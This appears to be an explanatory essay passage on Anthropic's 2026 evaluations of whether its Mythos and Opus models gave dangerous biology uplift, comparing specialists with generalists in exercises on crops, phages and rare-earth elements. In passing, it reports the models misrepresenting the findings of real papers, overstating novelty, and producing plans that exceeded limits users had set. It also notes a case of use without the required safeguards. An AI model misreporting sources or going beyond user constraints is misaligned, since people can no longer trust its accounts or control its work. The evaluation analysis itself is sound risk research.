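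More reliable models should reduce this advantage, unless the remaining errors are much harder for non-experts to catch. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, a common fault of earlier models, but it occasionally misrepresented the findings of real papers. Anyone can check whether a paper exists, but recognising a misleading account of its findings usually requires familiarity with the field.

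The next table uses invented numbers to show why this matters. Each model makes 100 statements.

| | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the model makes | 20 | 10 |
| Errors a generalist catches | 10 | 1 |
| Errors a specialist catches | 15 | 6 |
| Errors left in the generalist's plan | 10 | 9 |
| Errors left in the specialist's plan | 5 | 4 |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but the specialist's plan still has five fewer errors than the generalist's. The generalist barely benefits because they would have caught most of the eliminated errors anyway. Nobody has measured these rates for real users, so it is unclear whether newer models' errors are subtle enough to preserve the specialists' advantage.

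This could also partly explain why specialists did not stand out in the crop exercises. Nobody carried out the plans, so graders could deduct points only for errors they noticed. If specialists removed subtle mistakes that the graders would have missed, their scores would not reflect the improvement. A test in the laboratory or the field would be more likely to reveal it.

### Two exercises with Mythos 5.2

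Anthropic announced the next versions in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the accompanying system card, quotes results from two more 16-hour exercises, each with 16 participants. One was on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was on rare-earth elements.

A team of phage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score. This is consistent with specialists still having an advantage, but one win is weak evidence. If half the teams were specialists and the two groups were equally good, a specialist team would win half the time. The winning report was far from a workable plan, since no report from any model tested so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

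Such low scores make it harder to compare the groups. When even the best teams fail on feasibility, experts' useful knowledge may not raise their scores, because other problems would still make their plans unworkable. Feasible plans may have been easier to produce in the crop exercises, so the difference between the results could come from the tasks rather than the models.

The graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports written with Mythos 5.2 if they didn't have the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests that Mythos 5.2, the newer model, helped people produce more in the same time. But the estimate for the crop exercise with the older Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, so these estimates depend heavily on the task and the graders, and can't be used to track progress from one exercise to another.

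Thirteen of the 16 people in the phage exercise and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. If experts and non-experts both felt this way, both groups probably gained a great deal, but their answers do not show which gained more.

According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. A phage expert would probably recognise that such an idea was not new, while a generalist might spend much of the 16 hours developing it.

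### Why Anthropic judged that the models fell short of CB-2

Anthropic decided that none of its models from this period had reached CB-2, although it treated them as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Evidence about specialists and generalists | CB-2 judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialists | Not reached, with less confidence than before |
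| Mythos 5.1 | September | Specialists marginally ahead | Not reached |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 across all tests | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Phage experts wrote the highest-scoring report | Not reached |

The decision on Mythos 5 was the closest. Besides the crop exercise, Anthropic gave two main reasons to think the model might have crossed the threshold. Several experts reported that it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. It was also the best of the models tested at predicting which modified versions of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble correctly. Potentially misleading data made earlier models' predictions worse on this task, but not those of Mythos 5. Anthropic saw this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

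However, the model rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new, and its judgment was poor on open-ended problems. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway. In the trial with five three-person teams, participants reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also noted that it could not test the designs in a laboratory, and that AI models generally perform worse in real work than on clearly defined tests.

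Differences between clearly defined and open-ended tasks may explain much of the conflicting evidence. When a task has a measurable answer, Mythos 5 can match or exceed skilled people, and the user's knowledge matters less. The results depend more on the user when someone has to choose a goal, reject a bad idea or notice that several small problems add up to a large one. The crop exercise fell between the two because it required new ideas but gave every team the same well-defined problem.

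A model can stay below the CB-2 threshold while giving experts a large and dangerous gain, because making only world-leading specialists faster is not enough to reach it. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up the development of novel weapons by well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It expected the model to provide significant help "even (or perhaps especially) to experts in biology".

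Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had improved modestly but had the same basic weaknesses. Generalists and specialists both reported that the model did not supply ideas they lacked, and it tended to produce the same design however they prompted it. Its plans sometimes exceeded limits that users had set, such as staff numbers or laboratory space. Biology experts gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4, the same as Mythos Preview, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 later in September, because that model had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

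OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology, which means it considers their help to novices potentially dangerous. The rating also leaves open whether novices gain more than experts.

### Weaknesses in the CB-2 judgments

Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, which is a serious limitation. Two thought the model was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few ratings this far apart, replacing one expert could substantially change the overall result. The experts may have worked on different problems or had different skill with the model, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

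Most participants used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its refusals removed, and Anthropic suspected that this version had somewhat worse judgment than the final one. The company thought the final model had similar weaknesses, so it kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence. If the weaker judgment mainly affected people who couldn't correct it, these tests would have underestimated what generalists could do with the final model.

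Anthropic's automated tests don't depend on experts' opinions, but they may underestimate what a determined team could achieve. In the RNA sequence task from Dyno Therapeutics, the 57 human participants had up to three hours, and each model had two hours of computing time and up to one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). At Mythos 5.2's price, a million output tokens cost $40, probably much less than three hours of a specialist's time, and a well-funded group could spend far more.

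Models seem to do better with more resources. In a second version of the test, Anthropic gave them eight earlier attempts to learn from, twice as many tokens and a 24-hour limit. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The models' ordinary scores are therefore not an upper limit on what they can do, though a good score on a sequence task is still weak evidence that a generalist could manage an entire project.

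Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he criticised how Anthropic reached its decisions. He thought the company collected a lot of data and then relied on an overall impression, and he wanted it to specify what results would have changed its decision. Each model in the series was a modest improvement on the last, and he expected someone would eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses. He doubted this kind of testing would catch such a change in advance.

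The crop exercises illustrate his objection. If two generalist teams beating every specialist was not enough to cross the threshold in June, it is unclear what result would have been. Anthropic had good reasons not to rely on one small exercise, but it could have decided beforehand how many teams it needed and how small the specialists' lead would have to be. A larger exercise that included teams without AI would also show whether generalists had gained more from AI than specialists.

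### Different versions for different users

The tests measure what people can do with a model whose biological safeguards are off, but most people do not have access to one. Fable 5.2, the public version, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but adds strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

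When the safeguards on Fable 5 detected a request for advanced biological research, Anthropic's apps passed it to a less capable Claude Opus model. Anthropic planned to give vetted users access to the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. The company introduced this arrangement with Mythos 5 because it thought AI might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

OpenAI's 2024 study also gave experts a less restricted model than it gave students. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction when it releases its models. Even if an unrestricted model helped generalists more than specialists, specialists at approved organisations could gain more in practice, because their version would answer their questions fully.

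The difference may not last if the safeguards fail or the company applies them inconsistently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic also disclosed one case in which people had used its models without the required biological safeguards. It fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.
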